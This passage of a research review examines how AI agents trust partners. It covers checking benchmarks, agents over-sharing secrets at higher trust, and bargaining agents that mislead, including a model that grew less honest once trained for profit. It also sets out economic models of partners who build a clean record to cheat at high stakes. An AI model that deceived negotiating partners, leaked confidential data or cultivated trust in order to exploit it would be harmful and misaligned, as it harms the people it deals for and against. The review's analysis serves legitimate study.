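*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about relying on, checking or helping imperfect partners. The rules give the cost of every action and the chance of every outcome, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. They could therefore tell whether a particular check was worthwhile, whereas Chen could tell only that agents checked less than before.

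GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62%, and the weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, in 57%. In one group of 74 scenarios, the model first had to decide whether to pay to test a partner. Testing was a waste of money in 32 of these, but Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Six of the seven models bought needless tests, and more than half of these tests could not have improved any later decision.

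The waste was sometimes small. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a source, which would reduce its later losses by only 0.046. Every model except Sol bought the test, which raised the total expected cost from 10.009 to 10.262, about 2.5%. Some models also checked too little. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped the test in eight of the 42 scenarios where it was worth buying.

A model can learn whether a partner is reliable by relying on it. In a route-planning scenario, a model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, or only one of them. Reserving both cost slightly less in the first round (1.837 against 1.860), but a success would not reveal which adviser had been right. Reserving one showed whether that adviser was reliable, and reduced the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower first-round cost in 14 of 15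 such scenarios. But in seven closely matched scenarios where it could buy the information as an explicit audit, it bought the audit every time.

Chu and Huang therefore consider the number of checks a poor measure of whether an agent trusts appropriately. Better estimates of a partner's reliability didn't solve the problem either. When Chu and Huang gave Haiku 4.5 the exact probabilities in a smaller set of scenarios, it corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

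The benchmark can't show whether a model learns to become less vigilant over 11 games, because each scenario has only three decisions and the rules describe the partners in advance. It also includes only one run of each scenario per model.

### Honest mistakes and scheming teammates

The experiment is evidence about trust in a teammate's competence, because D gained nothing by giving a wrong answer and its errors didn't depend on whether anyone was checking. In the bolt trade, D would be a supplier with a faulty sensor, not one that substitutes cheaper steel. When D was always right, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents never checked it, and GPT-5.1's checked it about once every 17 games. Skipping checks saves money if the teammate only makes occasional mistakes. A teammate waiting for a chance to betray the agents would have faced almost no checks, although a volunteer's death would have given them a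 reason to start checking again.

The experiment has other limits. The puzzles were one- and two-digit sums, which an agent can check almost perfectly for a coin. Checking another agent's software takes more work and can miss faults. Each model had only five runs with a reliable D and ten for each schedule of failures, and Chen presents the differences between models as descriptive. The stakes stayed the same, unlike in the investment games described later. Chen measured only checking, so the results don't show whether agents also reveal more to teammates they trust.

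The nearest test with a deceptive teammate comes from El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), who ran 720 trials of a four-player stag hunt with six families of models. Some agents promised to cooperate and then defected. The others detected this within one round, but a substantial fraction kept cooperating despite being exploited repeatedly. Cooperation brought a benefit only if everyone took part, so the group could not recover while the deceivers remained. Detection was easy because checking required no extra effort, so the study doesn't show how agents would treat a partner whose betrayal took a lot of effort to discover.

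Suspecting betrayal can also lead agents to punish honest failures. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which language-model agents tried to identify saboteurs among themselves. Technical problems had made GPT-5 unusually quiet, and DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. DeepSeek claimed to have found the word "EGG" hidden in the white space of a script GPT-5 had written. The group voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5, which was innocent.

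## What do language-model agents give away when they trust more?

An agent that trusts its partner may check it less and also share more information with it. Sharing more than the task requires risks a loss, the size of which depends on the partner. For example, a purchasing agent ordering bolts for a factory has to give the supplier a size, a grade and a delivery date, but it also has access to the factory's account passwords and the highest price the factory would pay. If the agent mentions that price, an honest supplier may ignore it, and the factory loses nothing, but a supplier looking for an advantage will charge more.

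### More than the task requires

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents reveal more to partners they trust. A custodian agent held sensitive information, and a seeker agent asked for its help. The researchers set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, then checked whether its answers revealed more than the task required.

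They illustrate this minimum with a payroll. A project manager's agent needs next quarter's staff costs for a budget, and the custodian holds everyone's name, job title, salary and home address. The minimum answer is a single total, such as $50,000 a month. A more forthcoming custodian might add that senior engineers earn $8,000 on average and mid-level engineers $6,000. If the team has only one senior engineer, that average reveals her salary without naming her. The most forthcoming custodian would send the full list of names and salaries.

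The over-exposure rate is the share of exchanges in which the custodian's final answer reveals more than the minimum. A custodian that adds salary details to three out of ten budget answers has a rate of 0.3. The rate doesn't reflect how much the custodian reveals, so an unnecessary average counts the same as a list of home addresses.

Xu and colleagues analysed 1,488 exchanges across 19 scenarios, although the payroll isn't one of them. The scenarios are set in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars, and the secret is often a password. The study used three frameworks, the software that runs the agents and passes messages between them. The table shows the over-exposure rates on one of these, AgentScope.

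| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Every model leaked more often at higher trust. GPT and Llama-3-8B, a small model the researchers ran on their own machines, leaked at the same rate at low trust, so testing only at that setting wouldn't have shown a difference between them. Most of GPT's increase came as trust rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and most of Llama's came between 0.5 and 0.9.

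The framework also mattered. As trust rose from 0.1 to 0.9, DeepSeek's rate increased from 0.12 to 0.50 on AgentScope, from 0.26 to 0.47 on LangGraph and from 0.38 to 0.56 on AutoGen. At low trust, switching from AgentScope to AutoGen raised the rate by 0.26, as much as raising trust from low to high did on average.

Xu and colleagues measure sensitivity to trust as the variance of the three rates, which they call authorization drift. They report that LangGraph had the highest drift, at 0.0296. But LangGraph's average rates (0.261, 0.462 and 0.468) give a variance of about 0.009, compared with 0.027 for AgentScope. On those averages, AgentScope was the most sensitive of the three frameworks.

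A larger comparison, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), ran the same 485 scenarios on eight frameworks and also found big differences between them. Leakage was between 21% and 43% on four, including AutoGen and LangGraph, and below 0.7% on the other four. Most of it occurred in places the user doesn't see, such as the inputs and outputs of software tools. Xu and colleagues switched tools off and counted only final answers, so their method would miss these leaks.

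### What the trust setting changes

Part of the link between trust and leakage may come from the experiment's design. Xu and colleagues write that the trust setting works through two functions. One controls how strictly the custodian guards information, including how readily it refuses a request. The other controls how much detail it gives, including whether it adds records about individuals. If the experimenters loosen both as they raise trust, leakage should rise almost by definition. The experiment can then show how much each model leaks under looser rules, but not that trust leads a model to loosen the rules itself.

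The published prompts suggest the manipulation may have been simpler. Most of them change "You don't trust Jay at all" to "You trust Jay very much" and have no separate wording for the middle setting. If this wording was the only change, the result is less circular, because the model had to work out what trusting Jay implied. Xu and colleagues don't report how much each of the two functions contributed, and leave logging them to future work.

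Some prompts also give the custodian a reason for its trust. In one Mars scenario, a medical officer has abused supplies before in the low-trust version and has proved responsible in the high-trust version. A custodian that gives him more access in the second case may simply be using good judgment.

In other scenarios, sharing the secret is arguably right. In one, a gold warehouse catches fire, the manager can't carry out all the gold alone, and the company faces bankruptcy if it burns. An employee asks for the warehouse password so he can help. On AgentScope, the GPT and DeepSeek custodians always over-shared at medium and high trust, and never at low trust. Xu and colleagues' strictest baseline, which they call a conservative upper bound, counts any release of sensitive information as over-exposure, even if it saves the company.

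In about eight of the 19 scenarios, the seeker has a hidden purpose, such as obtaining a password under false pretences. Xu and colleagues nevertheless present their work as a study of unintentional disclosure during cooperation, in contrast to experiments in which one agent attacks another. The overall rates therefore include both over-sharing with harmless colleagues and disclosure to deceivers.

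Xu and colleagues give separate rates for some types of request: 0.41 for urgent or out-of-scope requests and 0.20 for overtly malicious ones, such as impersonation. They conclude that trust is most dangerous in benign collaboration. The figures support this only if danger means how often custodians leak, not how much harm the leaks do. If the two types of request were equally common, and a leak to an impersonator did more than twice the harm of a leak to a colleague in a hurry, impersonators would do more damage overall.

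The individual results are also rough. The study reports six combinations of model and framework, each with 19 scenarios and three levels of trust. Each condition has about four exchanges on average, and many single-scenario rates are exactly 0 or 1.

Buyl and colleagues tested more cleanly how a statement about trust affects a model, though they measured persuasion instead of disclosure. One agent sent another an argument against its answer to a contentious yes-or-no question. The researchers kept the argument identical for each question and model and varied what came before it. Telling the second agent that it deeply trusted its partner raised the rate at which it switched answers by about 17 percentage points on average. Telling it only that its partner was another AI added about one point. Three rounds of small talk added 16 to 18 points, although small talk is no evidence that a partner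 is right. An agent that trusts on such grounds gives away some of its own judgment, which is harmless if the partner's argument is sound.

### The missing benefit

Xu and colleagues call their result a paradox because they say trust also helps agents complete their tasks. They report that Llama's task success rose from about 0.05 at low trust to 0.22 without a trust instruction and 0.71 at high trust. But these figures are the same as Llama's over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for task success plots over-exposure. The paper defines two metrics, the over-exposure rate and its variance, and neither measures task completion.

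Xu and colleagues don't seem to have measured the benefit. They may have treated the two outcomes as one, since a seeker that wants a password succeeds whenever the custodian leaks it. But such a success doesn't show that the pair did useful work together. Even so, the claim has spread, and *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) assumes that higher trust between agents "raises task success".

Nobody can say whether the extra leakage is worth accepting until someone measures the benefit of higher trust. Suppose one partner in 100 would misuse a leaked secret, causing a loss equal to 400 laboratory tests. For DeepSeek on AgentScope, going from low to high trust would then add 0.38 × 0.01 × 400, or about 1.5 tests, to the expected loss from each exchange. High trust is worthwhile only if it saves more than that by reducing delays, refusals and repeated requests.

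*PrivacyPeek* (2026) measured usefulness and exposure separately, recording how many tasks ten agents completed and whether they also collected data outside the task's scope. The agents that completed more tasks tended to collect more of this data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This compares different models, not different levels of trust, and a more capable agent may read more of everything. Agents that were about equally useful could also differ in exposure. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86% of their tasks, but when the researchers questioned them afterwards, GPT-5.1 disclosed private data in 25% of cases and Sonnet 4 in 58%.

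In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) did measure a benefit from trust. Five agents negotiated over a series of projects, settling matters such as budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each game, the agents scored one another's trustworthiness from 0 to 1 and carried the scores into the next game.

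The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone didn't significantly improve their results. When the researchers also told them how to use the scores in their decisions, agreement rates rose by up to 23 percentage points. The scores helped agents tell reliable partners from unreliable ones, whereas the setting in Xu and colleagues' experiment raises trust even when the seeker is a fraud.

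More agreements aren't always better, however, and agents can give away value even without trust scores. In Sarker and colleagues' baseline games, which had no such scores, GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning switched off had an agreement rate of 99.5%. But it also had a 67.8% rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than it would have received by walking away.

### Splitting secrets and adding a guardian

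Xu and colleagues tried two defences on DeepSeek and Llama. The first splits a secret among several custodians and requires a minimum number of parts to reconstruct it. With three custodians and a minimum of two parts, one overly trusting custodian can't give away the password. The second adds a guardian agent that coaches the custodian in confidentiality and reviews each answer before the custodian sends it. The guardian can allow an answer, cut it down, block it or ask for verification.

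| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no defence | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek, split secrets | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, split secrets | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Both defences roughly halved Llama's leakage at high trust and cut DeepSeek's by about a fifth, but more than a third of high-trust exchanges still leaked something. At low trust, splitting secrets increased leakage for both models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages custodians exchange to combine and verify the parts, some of which count as slight exposure under their strict measure. For Llama, both defences slightly increased leakage at low and medium trust.

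Xu and colleagues also report that splitting secrets reduced authorization drift by 80% for DeepSeek and 88% for Llama. These figures overstate the defence's benefit, because drift is the variance in leakage across trust levels. It falls when leakage at high trust drops, but also when leakage at low trust rises, and it would be zero for a custodian that leaked in every exchange.

The drawbacks of the defences are harder to assess. Xu and colleagues mention extra turns and delay but give no figures. They also say that the defences don't materially reduce task success, but they don't appear to have measured this. They recommend using both defences together, although they tested them only separately.

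Splitting a secret among custodians should work best when they make independent mistakes. A deceptive seeker can try the same story on each custodian, and if they all run on the same model with the same instructions to trust the seeker, a story that convinces one may well convince the rest.

### Over-sharing in newer systems

Xu and colleagues tested old models, so the study's rates are a poor guide to what current models would leak. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, and the paper gives no exact versions for the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Newer models still over-share, though. In one example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra inappropriately disclosed private information after someone in human resources asked it to send an update about a job candidate.

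*PiSAs* (2026) studied unintentional leaks from agents that several people in an organisation share, including leaks that reach another user through shared memory or messages between agents. Better system design reduced the leaks, but even state-of-the-art models couldn't reliably judge what was appropriate to pass on, or to whom.

Agents can also become more open without being told to trust. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose theirs. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, describes research in which several agents each made a harmless contribution, but the contributions together revealed something private. For example, if one agent gives the average salary of senior engineers and another mentions that the team has only one, together they reveal that engineer's salary.

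None of these findings shows that trust causes current models to over-share. A researcher could test this by keeping a current model's task and confidentiality rules fixed, varying only its partner's track record, and measuring completed work and leaked information separately.

### Lies and belief in bargaining

A partner in a negotiation almost always has a use for what it learns, whereas a partner in the over-sharing studies often has none. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used simulated bargaining over everyday goods such as rice, soap and bottled water to examine what agents reveal, lie about and believe.

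Each seller had a floor, the lowest price it should accept, and each buyer had a limit, the highest price it should pay. The limit was always above the floor, so a deal could benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, the two agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied whether each agent knew the other's floor or limit exactly or knew only the range it came from.

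Each of five models played both roles in conversations with itself. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation and scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 means an outright lie, 1 a misleading but technically true claim, and 2 keeping quiet about anything that would hurt the speaker's interests. On the credulity scale, 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically, and higher scores mean accepting them more readily.

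When only one side knew both prices, all five models misled their partners. The informed agents' average honesty scores were between 1.01 and 1.26, so misleading claims were more typical than outright lies. The uninformed agents were mildly credulous, with average scores between 2.25 and 2.69. When neither side knew the other's price, most models were more sceptical, scoring below 2. Averaged over all scored conditions, Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest, at 1.11, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B were the most honest, at about 1.36.

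Informed sellers got 28% to 42% of the gains from trade (the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay), and informed buyers got 32% to 37%. Their uninformed partners took nearly all the rest, although game theory predicts that the informed agent will capture most of the gains.

One negotiation over a six-pack of water suggests why. The buyer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a limit of $4.88 and knew the seller's floor was $3.03. It claimed that most stores sold the water for well under $4, although its instructions gave $4.88 as the price it would otherwise pay. The judge rated the seller fairly credulous. But the buyer had opened at $3.50, well above the floor, and the seller, not knowing the buyer's limit, had opened at $4.75. They agreed on $4.10, which gave the seller 58% of the gains.

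Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the lies weren't credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed agent's ambitious opening offer didn't face the same scrutiny. An agent can therefore sound trusting in its messages and still bargain hard over the price. The credulity score reflects how an agent responded to its partner's claims, so it doesn't directly measure what the agent gave up.

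The experiment can't show that an honest agent would have earned as much, because nobody instructed an informed agent to tell the truth. An honest agent might have done even worse. The five models earned almost the same average gains despite their different honesty scores, but this was nearly inevitable because each model played against itself. Whatever it gained as a buyer it lost as a seller, so its average had to be about half whenever it reached a deal.

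Agents that told the truth did not always lose much money by it. In one negotiation over bananas, a GPT-5.2 seller volunteered that the lowest price it would accept was $1.20. The buyer, whose limit was $2.00, had already offered $1.40, and they settled at $1.55. The seller got 44% of the $0.80 between the two limits, even though it had revealed the number it had most reason to hide. A buyer set on exploiting the disclosure could have refused to go above $1.40.

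### When a partner learns to exploit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the share of the gains it captured. They didn't reward lying, but the model became less honest as its profits rose. When they trained only the buyer, its honesty score fell by about 0.35 where it knew both prices. When they trained only the seller, its score fell by up to 0.72.

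When the most aggressive trained seller faced an untrained buyer, the average deal price was slightly above the buyer's limit. The buyer lost the equivalent of about 3% of the gains from trade, whereas it had kept 63% against the untrained seller. The trained seller's deal rate was about 28 percentage points lower than the untrained seller's, but it still did better overall.

This loss came from the offers. Greater credulity doesn't seem to explain it, since the judge found the buyer no more credulous than before. In one example, from a version trained in both roles, the seller politely proposed finding a fair price for both parties but asked $7.00 for salt that the buyer should have bought for no more than $6.17, and they settled at $6.50. Training one model in both roles also made it fail to reach a deal more often, so in some conditions buyer and seller together earned less than before.

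An agent can also get a worse deal because its partner is better at bargaining. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which weaker seller agents earned up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. A weaker seller could check every claim its partner made and still get a poor price.

The bargaining experiments don't vary trust directly, and the agents remember nothing from one negotiation to the next, so lying doesn't lose them any later trade. The experiments suggest that limits on what an agent can accept matter as much as its scepticism. If a separate program had rejected every price above the buyer's limit, the trained seller could not have pushed the buyer into a loss, however much the buyer trusted it. The seller could still have overcharged up to that limit, and if the buyer had revealed the limit, the seller could have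 aimed for exactly that price.

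## What does a good record at low stakes say about high stakes?

The bargaining agents in the last section always met as strangers, but a purchasing agent usually has a record of past orders, most of which tend to be small. Suppose a supplier has delivered 100 good batches of bolts, and the factory now wants to place one order as large as all of those together and pay in advance. The record is good evidence that the supplier can make bolts, but much weaker evidence that it will deliver once it has the money.

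### A hundred clean deliveries

Suppose 80% of suppliers are reliable and never fail. Another 10% are careless and fail 5% of the time, whatever the stakes. The last 10% are patient exploiters, which deliver perfectly at low stakes and cheat at high stakes. The purchasing agent can't tell which kind a supplier is, but it can update these shares using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each group's share by the probability that a member would produce the observed record, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

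A reliable supplier and a patient exploiter are both certain to complete 100 small tasks without a failure. A careless supplier has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of doing so, or about 0.6%. After 100 clean tasks, the shares are therefore

careless: (0.1 × 0.006)/(0.8 + 0.1 × 0.006 + 0.1) ≈ 0.07%

exploiters: 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1 × 0.006 + 0.1) ≈ 11.1%

| Clean small tasks | Reliable | Careless | Patient exploiters |
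|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 6.2% | 10.4% |
| 50 | 88.1% | 0.8% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 88.8% | 0.07% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 88.9% | Almost 0 | 11.1% |

The exploiters' share rises slightly because careless suppliers drop out while the exploiters remain. It never falls below its starting point, however many small tasks follow, because a record can separate two groups only if they behave differently while the buyer compiles it.

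After the 100 successful tasks, the chance that the next small order fails drops from 0.5% to about 0.003%, while the chance that a large order fails rises from 10.5% to 11.1%. Taddeo's score, the share of past attempts that succeeded, would be 1 in both cases. The purchasing agent has good reason to test fewer small batches, but no more reason than before to pay for a large order in advance.

A spotless record could even be a mildly bad sign. Suppose reliable suppliers make one mistake in 1,000 tasks, while exploiters are careful enough to make none. After 1,000 tasks, exploiters would make up about 25% of the suppliers with clean records. This assumes that exploiters are more careful than honest suppliers, which may be true of a supplier planning a large theft.

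A good record is also limited evidence of competence. Crane bolts were worth testing if more than one batch in 400 was bad. A supplier with that failure rate has a 78% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. That chance falls to 5% only after about 1,200 tasks, so the buyer needs a record about that long. The work also has to be similar, since a supplier that makes good 8 mm bolts may never have made the large ones a crane needs. But with a long enough record of the same work, the buyer can settle whether the supplier is competent using small orders alone.

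### When a self-interested partner turns

A patient exploiter doesn't have to be malicious. It may just be a supplier that compares what it would gain by cheating with what it would lose. Suppose honest trade is worth v to it in every round, and cheating ends the relationship. The supplier values a payment in the next round at δ times the same payment now, where δ is less than 1 because later money is worth less and because the relationship may end anyway. The future it gives up by cheating is worth

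δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

The supplier stays honest only if the gain from cheating is no more than a certain limit, which is 9 when v = 1 and δ = 0.9. It therefore stays honest when cheating would gain it 1 and cheats when cheating would gain it 10, even though its character is the same in both cases.

A buyer that has only seen the supplier resist a gain of 1 can conclude that the supplier's limit is at least 1. A supplier with δ = 0.5 has a limit of exactly 1, and one with δ = 0.99 has a limit of 99, yet both would have the same record. The buyer can't observe δ, which can change without warning. If the supplier decides to close its business next month, its limit falls almost to zero.

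The calculation also assumes that the buyer notices every betrayal. If the buyer detects only one in ten, the supplier risks only a tenth of its future business, and its limit falls from 9 to 0.9. It would then cheat for a gain of 1, which it resisted while the buyer tested everything.

The limit applies to the supplier's own gain, so a record of honesty on shelving bolts is fairly good evidence of honesty on crane bolts bought in the same quantity at the same price, but poor evidence of honesty on a single large prepaid order. If every future order were also ten times as large, v would rise to 10 and the limit to 90, so a lasting increase in trade is less dangerous than one exceptional order.

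### Honesty as an investment

Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied agents that earn trust in order to exploit it later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent deciding whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it benefits from giving accurate information or useful service for a while. Even an enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend until it can gain enough from a lie to justify losing its reputation. More encouragingly, the theory explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

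An enemy may tell the truth for a long time even if honest dealing earns it nothing. Suppose the supplier's agent advises the purchasing agent once a month on what to buy. The supplier gains 1 by lying about a small decision and 30 by lying about a large one. One decision in 20 is large, the discount factor δ is 0.95, and the purchasing agent believes the advice until it discovers a lie, then never listens again. Keeping its credibility until next month is worth about 14.6 to the supplier, so it tells the truth about every small decision and lies about the first large one. On average, the purchasing agent gets 19 pieces of honest advice before the lie.

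Later work largely kept this pattern. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments manage and exploit secret sources of intelligence, note that in the equilibria of such models, trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

An exploiter may also repeat the cycle. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy for a sender whose audience keeps updating its trust. The sender reports truthfully until trust reaches an upper level, S, then deceives its audience about bad products until trust falls below a lower level, s, and then starts telling the truth again. If s is 0.6 and S is 0.8, a trust score of 0.7 could belong to a sender that is rebuilding its reputation or to one that is using it up. To tell which, a buyer would need to know not only the current score but also whether it had been rising or falling.

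Honest mistakes make this kind of exploitation easier to hide. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to insiders whose information is sometimes wrong. When a forecast fails, the public can't be sure whether the forecaster lied or was mistaken, so a dishonest forecaster can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

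The same could happen with bolts. Suppose that in every 20 orders, 19 are worth 1 and one is worth 20. A careless supplier that fails on 5% of orders at random costs the buyer an average of 1.95 per 20 orders. A supplier that cheats only on the large order has the same failure rate but costs the buyer 20. If the buyer recorded the size of each failed order, the difference would soon be obvious. Over 100 orders, the chance that five random failures would hit all five large orders is about one in 75 million.

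### Temptations missing from the record

Most records leave out how tempted the partner was to cheat. A credit history counts a repaid loan the same whether the terms were easy or harsh. *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) analysed a market with this kind of record. In every period, each buyer meets a randomly chosen seller and sees only the seller's number of black marks, or recorded betrayals.

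If the buyer refuses to trade, both get nothing. If it trusts the seller and the seller honors that trust, both get 1. If the seller betrays it, the buyer loses 1 and the seller gets 1 + x, where x is the temptation. The temptation varies randomly from one encounter to the next, and only the seller ever learns it. After each period the seller stays in the market with probability s, which takes the place of δ here.

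In one of their examples, s is 0.6, the temptation is 2 in nine encounters out of ten and 10 in the other, and buyers never trust a seller with a black mark. The seller stays honest when the temptation is 2 and betrays when it is 10. If the temptation were always 2, the same seller would betray its first buyer, because a future of honest trade is worth only 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. The chance of a future temptation of 10 raises the value of a clean record to about 2.6, which is more than the 2 it would gain by betraying now. The seller is therefore honest on ordinary deals partly because it is waiting for a better opportunity to cheat.

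Buyers still gain by trusting this seller, because it honors their trust 90% of the time and they lose only 1 when it betrays them. If they lost more than 9 from a betrayal, they would do better not to trust it.

A clean record can also make betrayal more likely, because a seller with no black marks loses less by getting one than a seller close to exclusion does. Suppose buyers tolerate two black marks and exclude a seller at the third, s is 0.98, and the temptation is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 30. By the paper's formulas, a seller with no marks betrays whenever the temptation exceeds about 22.4, which happens in 25% of encounters. A seller with one mark betrays in 18% of encounters. A seller with two never betrays, because it would lose 49 by being excluded and the temptation is never more than 30.

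Aperjis and colleagues show that, in their model, telling buyers how many deals a seller has made doesn't raise the maximum number of black marks they can tolerate, even if the seller has made thousands of deals rather than ten. If it did, sellers with long histories would have so many marks to spare that they would betray buyers more than half the time, and buyers would stop trusting them.

These results depend on all sellers being alike. In this model, a record gives sellers an incentive to behave but is not evidence of their character. Real sellers differ in character, so a bad mark may also be a sign of a worse seller.

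### Cheating on expensive goods

Many rating systems for online markets give every sale the same weight. A seller can therefore earn a good rating on cheap goods and cheat on expensive ones. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested how well this works in a simulated market. Each run had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. Of the sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random half the time, and 250 followed a cheating strategy the researchers chose. An honest sale earned the seller 25% of the price. A cheating seller shipped nothing and kept the whole price, and the buyer found out two weeks later.

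Sellers using the strategy that exploits differences in value were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while trying to keep their ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. The table gives cheaters' average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's under five published rating systems.

| System | What the rating depends on | Profit from cheating at random | Profit from cheating on large sales |
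|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | The buyer's own experience | 122% | 146% |
| Beta | Counts of honest and dishonest sales, from all buyers | 63% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | Similar counts, but mainly the buyer's own once it has enough | 58% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh | The buyer's own experience, then other buyers' reports | 82% | 200% |
| Basic Trunits | Trust units, which a seller stakes in proportion to the sale | 0% | 35% |

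Under Beta, TRAVOS, and Yu and Singh's system, sellers made less by cheating at random than by being honest, but more by cheating on large sales. A designer who had tested these systems only against random cheats would have concluded that they worked. TRAVOS did worst, apparently because buyers who had long dealt with a seller relied on their own experience and missed other buyers' warnings when the seller began to cheat.

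Counting honest sales without considering their value can make a seller look more reliable than it is. For example, a seller might make 95 honest sales at $10 each and cheat on five at $1,000 each. A standard estimate from the counts, (95 + 1)/(100 + 2), puts its chance of being honest at 94%. Yet it delivered only 16% of the goods by value. Its profit was about $5,240, compared with about $1,490 if it had delivered everything.

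Basic Trunits avoids this by making the stake proportional to the price. A seller has to put up 100 times as many trust units for a $1,000 sale as for a $10 sale, and it loses them if it cheats. But sellers that cheated from the start and kept opening new accounts still earned 292% of honest sellers' profit under Basic Trunits, because each new account came with some free units.

Kerr and Cohen designed Basic Trunits themselves, and they report one example run for each system, though they say results varied little between runs. Only a third of the sellers were honest, which is probably a harsher market than most. But the researchers chose the cheaters' settings arbitrarily and didn't tune them, and all the buyers reported honestly, so a determined cheater in a real market might do better.

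Weighting sales by value also wouldn't stop a seller that cheats in phases. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that agents alternating between good and bad conduct can always find a cycle that exploits four trust models indefinitely, including Yu and Singh's. Under a fifth model, AER, no single cycle length works forever.

### Trusting a proven partner in a new game

People readily carry trust from one setting to another. Buntain and Golbeck (2015), in *Trust transfer between contexts*, recruited several hundred people online to play two games. Participants first played five rounds of the investment game with each of three partners, not knowing that the partners were programs. One partner always returned slightly more than the participant had invested, another never returned anything, and the third returned slightly more in the first two rounds and then nothing.

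Participants then chose one of the three as a teammate for a version of the board game Battleship. The winning team would share $50, but a player could also secretly sink a teammate's ships and keep all the money. (The researchers paid one real cent for each dollar in the games.)

Of the 175 participants who knew only how the investment game had gone, 160 chose the partner that had always repaid them. Others also saw each partner's supposed win rate at Battleship. In one group, the rates were 67%, 80% and 91%. Even when the partner that had repaid them had the lowest rate, 44 of 56 participants chose it. In another group, the rates were around 3%, 52% and 85%, and 48 of 57 still chose the partner that had repaid them, whichever rate it had.

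Buntain and Golbeck conclude that earlier trust influenced people more than objective information about skill. This may have been reasonable, because the new game also gave the teammate a chance to betray them. An honest teammate with a 67% chance of winning is worth $16.75 on average. A teammate with a 91% chance is worth less than that if it betrays the participant in more than about 26% of its wins, and two of the three partners had already kept participants' money. Choosing a teammate with a 3% win rate is much harder to justify, because it would be better than one that wins 85% of the time only if the stronger player nearly always cheated.

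The experiment shows how people choose partners. It couldn't test whether they choose well, because all the programs fired at random in Battleship, so no choice of partner was better than another. The change of setting may also have seemed small, because the stakes were tiny and, as Buntain and Golbeck point out, both games were simple online games for money.

The one partner that turned dishonest did so in the third round, early enough for participants to notice. A more patient exploiter would have repaid them in all five rounds and waited until Battleship to cheat them. With the evidence they had, participants could not have distinguished it from the partner most of them chose.

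### When small deals are informative

Some partners have a stable character, so their conduct at low stakes does predict their conduct at high stakes. An honest person may not calculate what a betrayal is worth, and a program may contain no instruction that depends on the size of an order. The 80% of suppliers that are reliable in the first example are like this, but the buyer can't tell them apart from the exploiters.

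A record of small deals can help identify dishonest partners if they sometimes cheat when little is at stake. Suppose 10% of partners are exploiters, who cheat on one small task in 100 because they are impatient or badly programmed. They would make up about 4% of the partners with 100 clean tasks and less than 0.1% of those with 500. A buyer that relies on a partner's character therefore needs evidence that partners who committed large frauds had usually cheated in small ways first.

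Ratings on eBay hint at this. Aperjis and colleagues cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that sellers took less time to go from their first negative rating to their second than from joining to their first. They suggest that sellers may differ in self-control or in how much they are tempted, so a first offence would reveal a lasting trait. Sellers may instead have less to protect once their reputation is damaged. Either way, the finding is about sellers who already had a bad rating, which a patient exploiter doesn't have.

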